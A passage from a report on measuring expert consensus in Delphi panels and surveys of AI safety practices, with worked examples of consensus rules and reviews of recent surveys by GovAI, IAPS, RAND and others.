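A quarter of the ratings lie at or below *Q*₁ and a quarter at or above *Q*₃. Organisers might require a median of at least 4 and an interquartile range (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) of at most 1. How easy a cut-off is to meet can depend on the size of the panel. Birko, Dove and Özdemir simulated panels of six to 50 people for *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi* (2015), and found that the interquartile range depended more on panel size than any of the other eight measures did.

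Combining tests does not always make a rule stricter. *Entrustment in physician-patient communication*, a study of medical training, required at least 80 per cent of ratings to be 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a median of at least 4 and an interquartile range of at most 1. Apart from small differences in how software calculates quartiles, any ratings that pass the first test also pass the other two. If at least 80 per cent of the ratings are 4 or 5, the median must be at least 4. Fewer than a quarter of the ratings are below 4, so the middle half lies between 4 and 5 and the interquartile range cannot exceed 1.

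A rule can instead measure how close panellists are to the median, *M*:

share within one point = 100 × (number of ratings from *M* − 1 to *M* + 1) ÷ *m*

share on the median = 100 × (number of ratings equal to *M*) ÷ *m*

A strict consensus rule requires at least 90 per cent of ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to fall on it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this rule for some of the ratings in an MIT-led panel, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

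The choice of consensus rule can decide the result. When Khodyakov and colleagues compared five common types of rule, the conclusions ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. In *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, von der Gracht (2012) identified 15 types of measure for consensus or stability and found that some researchers had misapplied statistical tests.

### A worked example with 12 panellists

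In this invented example, 12 panellists rate how strongly they agree that developers should commission an audit before releasing a model, then read the feedback and rate the practice again. The last column gives their ratings for a different practice, a ban on publishing model weights. The quartiles are the medians of the lower six and upper six ratings.

| | Audit, round 1 | Audit, round 2 | Ban on publishing weights |
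|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interquartile range | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Within one point of the median | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| On the median | 33% | 67% | 42% |
| At least 80% agreement | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| At least 90% within one point and over 60% on the median | Fails | Passes | Fails |

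In round 1, seven of the 12 panellists (58 per cent) rated the audit 4 or 5. Nine ratings were within one point of the median and four were exactly on it, so the item failed both rules. In round 2, ten panellists rated it 4 or 5, all 12 ratings were within one point of the median and eight were exactly on it, so it passed both.

In round 2, the ban gets the same 83 per cent agreement as the audit, but two panellists give it the lowest possible rating. Under the 80 per cent rule, those two ratings count the same as two ratings of 3. The ban would even pass the three-part rule from the study of medical training, because the interquartile range leaves out the lowest quarter of the ratings. Only the strict rule separates the ban from the audit. The two panellists who gave the lowest rating might know something the others have overlooked, for example that independent safety researchers depend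 on published weights.

However, the strict rule measures how closely panellists agree, not whether they support a practice. If all 12 panellists rated a practice 2, it would pass, and the consensus would be that developers should not do it. If six chose 4 and six chose 5, it would fail, because the median would be 4.5 and nobody can give that rating. Ojanen and colleagues counted a result as high consensus when two neighbouring points on the scale held more than 80 per cent of the answers. By this measure, their experts had a high consensus on the probability of severe restrictions on larger AI models, with 41 per cent thinking the restrictions unlikely and 41 per cent neutral. A report on safety practices should therefore publish the full distribution of ratings for each item and state which way the panel leaned, whatever rule it uses.

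### Measuring agreement on an order

For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's *W*. If *m* experts rank *n* items, organisers add up the ranks each item received. They subtract the average total from each of these totals, square the differences and add them to get *S*. Then

*W* = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*S* is largest when all the experts give the same order, and the formula divides *S* by that maximum. *W* is therefore 1 for identical rankings and 0 when every item has the same total.

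Suppose three experts rank four practices, with 1 as the best.

| Practice | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total | Squared difference from 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12.25 |
| Weight security | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Audits | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Staff newsletters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20.25 |

The squared differences add up to 35, so *W* = (12 × 35) ÷ (9 × 60) = 420 ÷ 540 = 0.78. Three people ranking four practices at random would reach 0.78 or more about 5 per cent of the time, so even a value this high could be due to chance.

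More than half of *S* comes from the newsletters, which everyone put last. If the organisers had left them off the list and the experts had kept the other three in the same order, *W* would have been 0.44. Organisers can therefore raise *W* by including obviously weak practices, even if the experts agree no more about the serious ones. A low *W* can also mean either that the experts' rankings are scattered or that the panel is split into opposing groups. If half the panel gives one ranking and the other half gives its reverse, every total is equal and *W* is 0.

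### What panellists see between rounds

The simplest feedback is a median for each item. In the worked example, however, the audit in round 2 and the ban on publishing weights had the same median and percentage agreement. A histogram of how many people chose each rating would show the two 1s. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend showing panellists a measure of the middle, a measure of the spread and the full distribution, and explaining what the statistics mean.

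Khodyakov and colleagues suggest conveying the reasons behind the ratings by grouping comments by the rating their writers gave and then identifying the main themes. For audits, panellists who gave low ratings might argue that auditors never get enough access to the model, while those who gave high ratings might describe a fault that only an outsider noticed. A panellist can then judge whether the objection applies to all audits or only to badly designed ones. It would be safer to let panellists read the original comments as well as the summary, with anything that identifies the writer removed.

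Panellists also need to see their own earlier ratings, because few people can remember 50 of them. Without this reminder, a panellist may change a rating only because they have forgotten the earlier one. Nearly all the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed reported giving panellists a summary of the group's answers, but only 46 per cent reported showing them their own. Some organisers also fill in the earlier rating for the next round, as Saeri and colleagues did on their risk panel. This saves panellists work, but an unchanged rating might then mean either that the panellist reconsidered it and kept it or that they skipped it. A tick box labelled "I have reviewed this rating" would help organisers tell which.

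Feedback can show each group's ratings separately, for example those of company staff and independent researchers. This would reveal whether staff rate costly practices lower than the researchers do. But only two of the 22 first-round respondents in the European study came from industry, so a separate histogram for them would come close to identifying them.

Khodyakov and colleagues also want the feedback to state whether the panel has reached consensus on each item. This carries a risk. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which people were more likely to move towards the group when told that agreement exceeded 75 per cent. For safety practices, it would probably be better to show panellists the ratings and reasons but wait until the last round to tell them whether they have reached consensus.

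### Telling consensus from stability

Consensus is how close the ratings are in one round, and stability is how little they change between rounds. If a panel gives a practice six 1s and six 5s in two successive rounds, the ratings are stable but there is no consensus. More rounds would probably not bring the two groups closer, and the organisers should report what divides them.

The audit example shows that a panel can reach consensus while its ratings are still changing. Suppose that between the rounds one panellist moved from 1 to 3, one from 2 to 3, one from 2 to 4, two from 3 to 4 and one from 5 to 4. Half the panel changed their ratings, but the median was 4 in both rounds. An organiser who compared only the medians would miss these changes. Another round would show whether the new ratings last.

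Researchers sometimes confuse consensus with stability. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for a medical panel, uses "stable consensus" for items with enough high ratings and a small spread relative to their average. But the spread in a single round cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. The protocol also compares medians, interquartile ranges and levels of agreement across rounds, which comes closer to measuring stability.

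Statistical tests can mislead as well. The study of medical training used McNemar's test, which compares how many people switched from disagreement to agreement with how many switched the other way. It treated answers as stable if the *p*-value was above 0.05. In the audit example, three people switched to a rating of 4 or more and nobody switched back. The exact test gives *p* = 0.25, so the answers would count as stable, even though agreement had risen from 58 to 83 per cent. Even if nobody switched the other way, at least six people, half of a panel of 12, would have to switch in the same direction for the test to detect a change. Small panels should simply publish how many people raised, lowered or kept their rating for each item.

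### When panellists leave

Attrition can look like convergence. Suppose that after round 1 of the audit example, the four panellists who gave ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 3 leave, and the other eight repeat their earlier answers. The remaining ratings are 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5. Without anyone changing their mind, agreement has risen from 58 to 88 per cent and the item now passes the 80 per cent rule.

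Losses on this scale are common. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that half the panel or more may drop out, and only 47 of the 113 people who registered for Hepworth and Rowe's study completed all three rounds. Some of those who leave may be busy, but others may be dissenters. An AI safety panel could be especially likely to lose dissenters if company employees leave when an item criticises their employer, or if sceptics tire of rating practices for risks they consider imaginary.

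Organisers can detect the problem by comparing the first-round ratings of panellists who stayed with those of panellists who left. In the example, agreement among the eight who stayed was 88 per cent from the start, so the whole rise came from the departures. Organisers can also carry forward each missing panellist's last rating, which brings agreement back to 58 per cent. This assumes that the feedback would not have persuaded any of them, so it is best to publish both figures.

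Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which the response rate was 61 per cent when organisers invited everyone to every round, and 46 per cent when they invited only those who had answered the previous one. Shorter questionnaires and reminders can help too.

### When to stop

Organisers can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the panel meets the consensus rule, or when the ratings stabilise. Most use a fixed number or do not explain their choice. In Diamond and colleagues' sample, 70 of the 100 studies ended after a set number of rounds, while consensus affected the decision to stop in only 23.

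Stopping at consensus has two weaknesses. Ratings can cross the threshold and then fall back, so an organiser who stops the first time an item passes will count some temporary agreement as final. Dissenters may also give in to end a tedious process. Khodyakov and colleagues therefore advise against stopping at consensus and recommend fixing the number of rounds in advance. Stopping when ratings are stable does not penalise disagreement, and they note that some specialists consider stability the best reason to stop, but it needs an exact definition before the study starts.

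Many organisers remove an item once it passes, to shorten the next questionnaire. An item that passes on its first rating therefore never gets a second one, and its result is no better than a single-round survey's. Items that panellists propose late need a second rating for the same reason.

A reasonable plan for a list of AI safety practices would be an open round for suggestions, followed by two rounds in which everyone rates every item. A further round could cover late additions and items whose ratings were still changing, if the organisers had defined "still changing" beforehand. They also need to decide what will happen to items that fail. According to a checklist reprinted in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, researchers should set out these steps in advance, along with the threshold for ending the process. In AI safety, the published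 results should include the failed items, with their ratings and the arguments on each side, because a regulator may still have to decide whether to require those practices.

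## Single-round expert surveys of AI safety practices

In the main single-round surveys of AI safety practices, experts answered different questions. One survey covered whether developers should follow a practice, another whether the practice would work, and a third how much safeguards would reduce the probability of a disaster.

### The 2023 survey of AGI labs

The best-known single-round survey is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The researchers invited 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 replied (55 per cent). Of these, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

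Respondents rated the 50 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). They had to answer 30 and could skip the other 20. The mean rating across all 50 was 1.39. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed.

Seven practices reached 98 per cent agreement, meaning that all but one of the 51 respondents agreed with each. Five of them also had the highest mean scores: risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, safety restrictions on how people use a model, and external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave. The other two were monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it. The remaining response was disagreement for audits and red teaming, and either neutral or unsure for risk assessments and capability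 tests.

Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model came last, with a mean of 0.4. The published percentages imply that 38 people answered this optional statement, of whom 16 agreed, 11 were neutral, five disagreed and six didn't know. It was the only practice without majority support. The next lowest means were for avoiding big jumps in capability between models (0.6), letting researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment (0.7), notifying people whom a model will harm (0.9) and notifying a government (0.9). Four of these five practices would give outsiders advance notice or access, while avoiding big jumps would mean holding back a product.

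The statement on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks of every kind, drew the most "I don't know" answers (25.5 per cent, or 13 people). Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents had not heard of either of the two frameworks it gave as examples. A similarly worded statement about information security standards drew about half as many "I don't know" answers and had a mean score of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for enterprise risk management. The researchers left "I don't know" answers out of the means but kept them in the percentages, so a practice can look unpopular partly because its name is unfamiliar. Another six people were neutral about enterprise risk management, so at most 63 per cent of all respondents could have agreed with the statement, or 84 per cent of those who did not answer "I don't know".

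Lab staff gave higher ratings overall than academics or people in civil society, but the pattern varied between practices.

| Mean agreement, from −2 to 2 | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine models before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
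| Notify a government before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Lab staff were also less supportive than other respondents of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant, and with groups this small some of them are probably due to chance. The overall differences between lab staff and the other two groups were significant, but the test pooled all the ratings. One enthusiastic person could contribute up to 50 high ratings, so the test treated 25 lab employees almost as if they were a thousand people. The evidence that lab staff are more supportive overall is therefore weaker than the published *p*-values suggest.

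### Criticisms of the 2023 survey

In 2025, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both evaluators rated the paper highly and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. The evaluators' criticisms concern who answered, where the statements came from, how abstract the statements were and what the researchers concluded from them.

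The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may have been over-represented. The researchers had acknowledged much of this, writing that their list probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggested that later surveys include safety engineers, people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and more junior researchers. They also pointed out that AGI safety and governance was a small field and that their 92 invitations covered many of its leading experts. This defence is fair if the survey is meant to describe opinion within the field. But people who consider the whole idea of AGI misguided were unlikely to be invited, so the results are weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

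The second evaluator noticed that some of the statements came from what labs were already doing or planning to do. The researchers had suggested that people closer to the technology support the practices more strongly, but lab staff may instead have been endorsing their own employers' policies. The evaluators also wanted an explicit rule for deciding which statements to include.

The most serious criticism is that the survey described practices abstractly, so respondents could agree with them in principle without considering their downsides. The first evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. Schuett and colleagues agreed that the abstract wording had probably raised the ratings, but called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find out which ideas had broad support so that others could work out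 the details.

Some of the statements were hard to reject because their wording was vague. They covered "appropriate" safety restrictions, "adequate" measures against espionage and a pause if a model showed "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. A person who wants almost no restrictions can still agree that labs should have appropriate ones. The statements also gave no dates, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the arrival of AGI. Vagueness cannot explain all of the agreement, however, because third-party audits are fairly specific and still reached 98 per cent agreement. The researchers' defence works if the survey is used to shortlist practices for further study, but it is much less convincing if a regulator wants to know which version of a practice to require.

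An evaluator also objected to the paper's conclusion that labs "need to improve their risk management practices". The ratings show what respondents thought labs should do, but the researchers did not ask them what labs were actually doing. The researchers had separately looked for public evidence of structures such as board risk committees and found none, so their conclusion also depends on that search.

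### Rating effectiveness

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether practices would reduce particular risks. They invited 303 experts, of whom 76 (25 per cent) completed the survey and another 29 started but did not finish it. The respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Only about six worked in industry, compared with 25 lab employees in the smaller 2023 survey.

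The researchers chose 27 measures from a literature review. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each one would effectively reduce four risks drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. The researchers told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Finally, respondents picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

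Three measures did best overall: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. Each had more than 60 per cent agreement for all four risks, and more than 40 per cent of respondents put it in their top ten. Almost two-thirds of respondents put audits in their top ten. The researchers recommended these three measures and five others.

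| Measure | Agreement that it would work, lowest to highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
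| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

A practice's rating can depend heavily on the risk it is meant to address. Agreement on filtering varied by 33 percentage points across risks, while agreement on whistleblower protections varied by only nine. A filter can screen for computer viruses or the genome of a dangerous pathogen, but it is harder to say what it would screen for to protect an election. An employee can report almost any kind of problem. In their comments, some respondents doubted that audits would detect bias or slow-moving harms, and others thought that emergency drills suited sudden disasters better than gradual damage to democracy.

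Audits had 98 per cent agreement in the 2023 survey but between 62 and 87 per cent in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The surveys asked different questions, and an expert could easily believe that developers should commission audits while doubting that audits would do much about discrimination. But the surveys also polled different experts, so the difference in questions may not explain the whole gap. Uuk and colleagues warn against treating a high effectiveness rating in their survey, which did not ask respondents to weigh the costs, as support for adopting a measure.

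Merging measures may also have affected the results. When the researchers first tested a list of 37 measures on 15 people at a conference in California, ethics reviews and dual control (requiring two people to approve critical decisions) were among the five lowest-rated. One participant remarked that recent events at OpenAI showed how ineffective ethics reviews could be. The main survey combined both measures with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams into one item, "risk-focused governance structures", which became one of the eight recommendations. Its ratings may reflect the stronger measures in the group, and a company could cite them to justify setting up an ethics board that few experts would have supported separately. The top-rated measure also combines two measures from the earlier list, safety incident reports and security information sharing.

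The evidence on feasibility is weak. Instead of rating a measure's effectiveness, respondents could mark it "not feasible" if the science or technology was too immature. No more than 9 per cent did so for any measure, and the researchers concluded that at least 91 per cent considered each measure technically feasible. However, respondents who did not choose this option may not have thought about feasibility. Only 24 of the 76 commented on it, and several of them doubted that developers could forecast a model's risks before training it or reliably remove harmful knowledge from it afterwards. The measure most often marked "not feasible" was checking customers' identities, which banks do routinely, so some respondents may have been thinking about practical or political obstacles rather than scientific or technological ones.

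The 2023 and 2024 surveys agree, but they are not fully independent. At least three people answered both, and the 2024 paper cites the 2023 paper as a source for 15 of its 27 measures. These include whistleblower protection, which appeared in the 2023 paper only as one of the 50 suggestions from respondents and received fairly high ratings in the 2024 survey.

### Rating research areas

Some practices are hard to carry out because nobody yet knows how to do them well. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts where more research would help. The survey, led from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covered 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The 53 respondents rated these areas from 1 to 5 on importance (how likely the research was to significantly reduce harm from AI) and tractability (whether $10 million could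 bring significant progress).

Naming a sum of money makes tractability much easier to judge, because respondents do not each have to imagine their own budget. According to IAPS's summary of *Expert Survey*, protecting model weights, securing supply chains and controlling access to models all rated high on importance but low on tractability. The low ratings may only mean that these problems need far more than 10 million dollars, and IAPS describes them as areas that need larger investments of time and research.

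Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Every area on systems of several interacting AI agents ranked in the top 30. The results complement the earlier surveys, in which respondents strongly supported capability tests. Experts can want developers to run these tests and still think they need a lot of improvement.

The researchers encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew. This avoids uninformed guesses, but it means that different people rated different areas, and specialists may overrate their own field. It also reduces the number of ratings per area. If each respondent had rated ten areas, for example, the average area would have had only five ratings. IAPS takes it as a sign of broad optimism that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but this would also be true of a pessimist who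 rated 20 areas and found only one both important and tractable.

### Rating thresholds

The 2023 survey found broad support for pausing development if a model showed "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but it did not define how dangerous was sufficient. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at Oxford, GovAI and the OECD asked how to set such limits. They defined a threshold as a predefined point above which a developer needs additional safeguards. It can be based on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or the probability and severity of harm.

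The researchers invited 379 experts, and 166 (44 per cent) took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. The survey had 98 statements, all optional, and used the same scale from −2 to 2. About 160 people answered the opening statements, but only about 113 answered the last ones. Even a single-round survey can therefore lose participants partway through, and the answers to its later statements may come from a more committed group.

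Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest could influence how they are set (1.54). They opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

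Unlike the 2023 survey, this one produced several negative means on an agreement scale, probably because it offered rival answers to the same question. Respondents could hardly agree both that companies alone should set thresholds and that governments alone should do so. A survey of safety practices could also offer rival answers. For example, asking whether the developer, a regulator or an independent body should choose the auditor would be more useful than finding again that a large majority favours audits.

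Respondents disagreed most about computing power. They were close to neutral on whether some thresholds should depend on it (0.28), but agreed that it should not be the only test of whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). Private-sector respondents tended to disagree with using computing power to decide which systems need further scrutiny (−0.17), while others tended to agree (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of making companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Lab staff in 2023 were similarly less supportive of notifying governments. With 98 statements, a few differences between the sectors would appear by chance, but this one is more believable because two surveys found similar results.

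Respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), but they may have meant different things by it. The researchers later acknowledged that the term could describe either a threshold that stays valid as technology changes or one that regulators update frequently. Respondents who wanted a fixed limit could therefore have chosen "strongly agree" along with those who wanted a constantly changing one.

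Alongside the survey, the researchers held a public consultation with six open questions, which drew 45 participants. Of these, 25 argued that computing power is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 suggested thresholds based on how people use a system or how many people it reaches. Some participants questioned whether thresholds were a suitable tool at all, an objection that the survey's ratings could not capture because the survey had not asked about it. The researchers admit that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The consultation ran from late July to 1 October, overlapping with the survey, and the survey's respondents did not rate the ideas that came out of it. The two exercises were separate single rounds, though at least three people took part in both.

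### Asking for probabilities

Two experts may both "strongly agree" that a safeguard would reduce risk even if one expects it to prevent most disasters and the other expects it to prevent one in a hundred. A survey can reveal this difference by asking each expert for the probability of a disaster with and without the safeguard.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and studies how to improve them, did this for biological risks. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's own summary of the study gives the median expert's probability of such an epidemic in 2028 under different conditions:

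| Condition | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's restrictions). Companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4 per cent figure is for all these safeguards together, so it does not show how much any one of them contributes.

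These figures have a unit, which makes it possible to calculate with them. If the median estimates are right, the safeguards would lower the probability from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that amounts to

0.0085 × 100,000 = 850

or at least 850 fewer expected deaths in that year. A government could compare this with the cost of screening DNA orders, but it could not do so with a mean agreement of 1.8. The calculation is only rough, because the difference between two medians need not equal the reduction that a typical expert expects.

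Asking for probabilities can also reveal disagreements that ratings don't show. In a later study by the institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak. A quarter of them put its probability at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. People in both groups could easily agree that AI companies should guard against biological misuse but would probably disagree about how much money to spend on doing so.

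Another advantage of forecasts is that events can prove them wrong. Most participants in the first study thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025. The result also matters for the risk estimates, because the median expert had put the probability of an epidemic at 1.5 per cent if AI matched such a team.

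The forecasters in the later study made the opposite mistake. They predicted the outcome of an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with access to language models would complete the three main tasks, and 12 per cent of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 40 and 30 per cent. The results show that an expert's precise forecast can be several times too high. They do not show what later models can do, because the trial used models from the summer of 2025.

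The estimates that matter most for choosing safeguards are the hardest to check. If the true probability of an epidemic in 2028 were 0.3 per cent, the chance of a year without one would be 99.7 per cent. If it were 1.25 per cent, the chance would still be 98.75 per cent, so a year without an epidemic would be little evidence for one estimate over the other. Forecasts about the effect of safeguards also depend on conditions that may never arise. It would be sensible to ask experts for some short-term forecasts too, as the later study did, because these at least show whose judgement has been reliable so far.

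### What a single round leaves open

A single-round survey is useful because it records what each expert thinks before the group can influence them. It also requires little effort from respondents, so organisers can approach hundreds of experts or cover a hundred topics. Such a survey may be enough to find practices that almost nobody in a field opposes.

A single-round survey is much less useful for practices that divide people. The 2023 researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, so they could only guess why so few supported notifying other labs. They suggested that some might have considered it infeasible, and participants in their workshop mentioned that antitrust law could discourage cooperation between labs. An expert worried about antitrust law might accept labs notifying a government instead, but the survey cannot show how many people had that worry. It also cannot show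 what the 17 people who were neutral or unsure would have decided after reading the arguments.

Asking experts for their reasons helps only partly if they can't respond to each other's reasons. Uuk and colleagues collected about 120 pages of comments and used a language model to help find patterns in them, but respondents did not see the comments before giving their ratings. One expert warned that incident reporting could produce more information than anyone could handle. Others who read this might have lowered their ratings of incident reporting or explained how aviation authorities cope with the same problem.

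When Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after three months, 65 of the 77 responded. By then the forecasters had learned the results of the trial and seen each other's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, but the middle half of the estimates became much closer together. Because the forecasters received the results and the predictions together, it is impossible to tell which had more effect.

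Researchers can turn a survey into the first round of a Delphi panel only if they prepare for it. The 2023 team kept views separate from names, so it could not have reminded respondents of their own ratings in a second round. It could have done so without revealing who they were if each respondent had entered the same random code in both rounds.

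## Multi-round panels on AI policy and AI risk

Three recent studies surveyed experts about AI over more than one round. A RAND panel assessed ways governments could influence AI developers, a European panel assessed policies for the EU, and a panel led from MIT and the University of Queensland assessed how serious different risks are and who should deal with them. None rated a list of safety practices, though RAND's panel came closest. It placed mandatory audits among the least promising options, less than two years after almost all respondents to the 2023 survey had agreed that labs should commission audits.

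### RAND's panel on laws and policies

In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three online rounds. The aim was to find measures that would reduce the chance of a catastrophe such as a major cyberattack, the use of a biological weapon or the loss of human control over AI (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

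The two most promising categories were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts were unsure how desirable and feasible most of the 11 categories were, and Romanosky and colleagues stress that even the best ones have limitations.

Some of the measures that did well would fit easily on a list of practices for developers. A company can pay outsiders who report faults in its models (a bug bounty) or promise not to sue researchers for testing a model in good faith (a legal safe harbour), and neither needs a new law. But each category covers many possible policies. One law on mandatory audits might require an outside examination of every frontier model before release, while another might require a yearly check of a developer's security.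 A category's low position therefore does not show what the experts would have thought of its best-designed version.

The number of experts who completed each round is unclear. RAND's summary gives a total of 24 experts but no breakdown by round. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), an entry on ThinkTankWeekly, a website that summarises think-tank publications, gives the number as 16. If 16 experts finished, a third of the panel dropped out, but the entry does not explain the figure, which may be a mistake.

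The missing counts matter because the experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories by the end of the study. If the most hopeful panellists left early, the average ratings would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind.

Events outside the panel may also have lowered the ratings. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Panellists who answered one round before that date and another after it had good reason to expect less from the federal government, regardless of the feedback they saw. To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the news, RAND would have needed a second group that re-rated the categories without seeing any feedback.

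According to ThinkTankWeekly, which does not give the scale, the experts rated the measures as most effective on AI developers (an average of 3.3), less effective on ordinary users (3.0) and least effective on malicious users (2.3). This order makes sense because a developer has offices, customers and a reputation to protect, whereas a criminal willing to build a weapon will probably ignore a rule about AI. The ratings support focusing a list of safety practices on developers, who can restrict what malicious users are able to do.

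Romanosky and colleagues conclude that comprehensive federal action is unlikely within five to ten years, and that progress may depend on US states, industry and non-governmental groups. A later RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, examines what business and civil society can do to fill gaps in government action. It uses interviews, a literature review and five tabletop exercises rather than a Delphi panel.

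Events since the panel met partly fit its expectations. California passed a law on frontier AI transparency in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. In October 2026, the White House and some leading AI companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection points to a weakness in any rating that rewards feasibility, since a measure can be easy to adopt because it requires very little.

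### The European policy Delphi

Ojanen and colleagues wanted to learn where European experts disagreed about AI governance and which policies might stay useful as the technology changed. They tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, then emailed 203 people in April 2024. The first round drew 22 responses and the second drew 19. Only 12 people answered both, so 29 took part in total.

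The researchers let new people join in the second round because they wanted as many perspectives as possible. They also asked new questions, so nobody re-rated an item, and they described only general findings from the first round instead of sending back the full results. Despite its name, the study was closer to two linked single-round surveys than to a Delphi panel, and it cannot show whether the experts persuaded each other. It did collect a wide range of opinions, as a policy Delphi should, but panellists in Turoff's original design also rated the arguments on each side, which these experts had no chance to do.

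In the first round, respondents rated the likelihood and desirability of eight statements about the future. For example, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, and 86 per cent considered this undesirable or very undesirable. Many respondents wanted robust global governance, but few expected it.

The researchers sorted the items into four bands of consensus.

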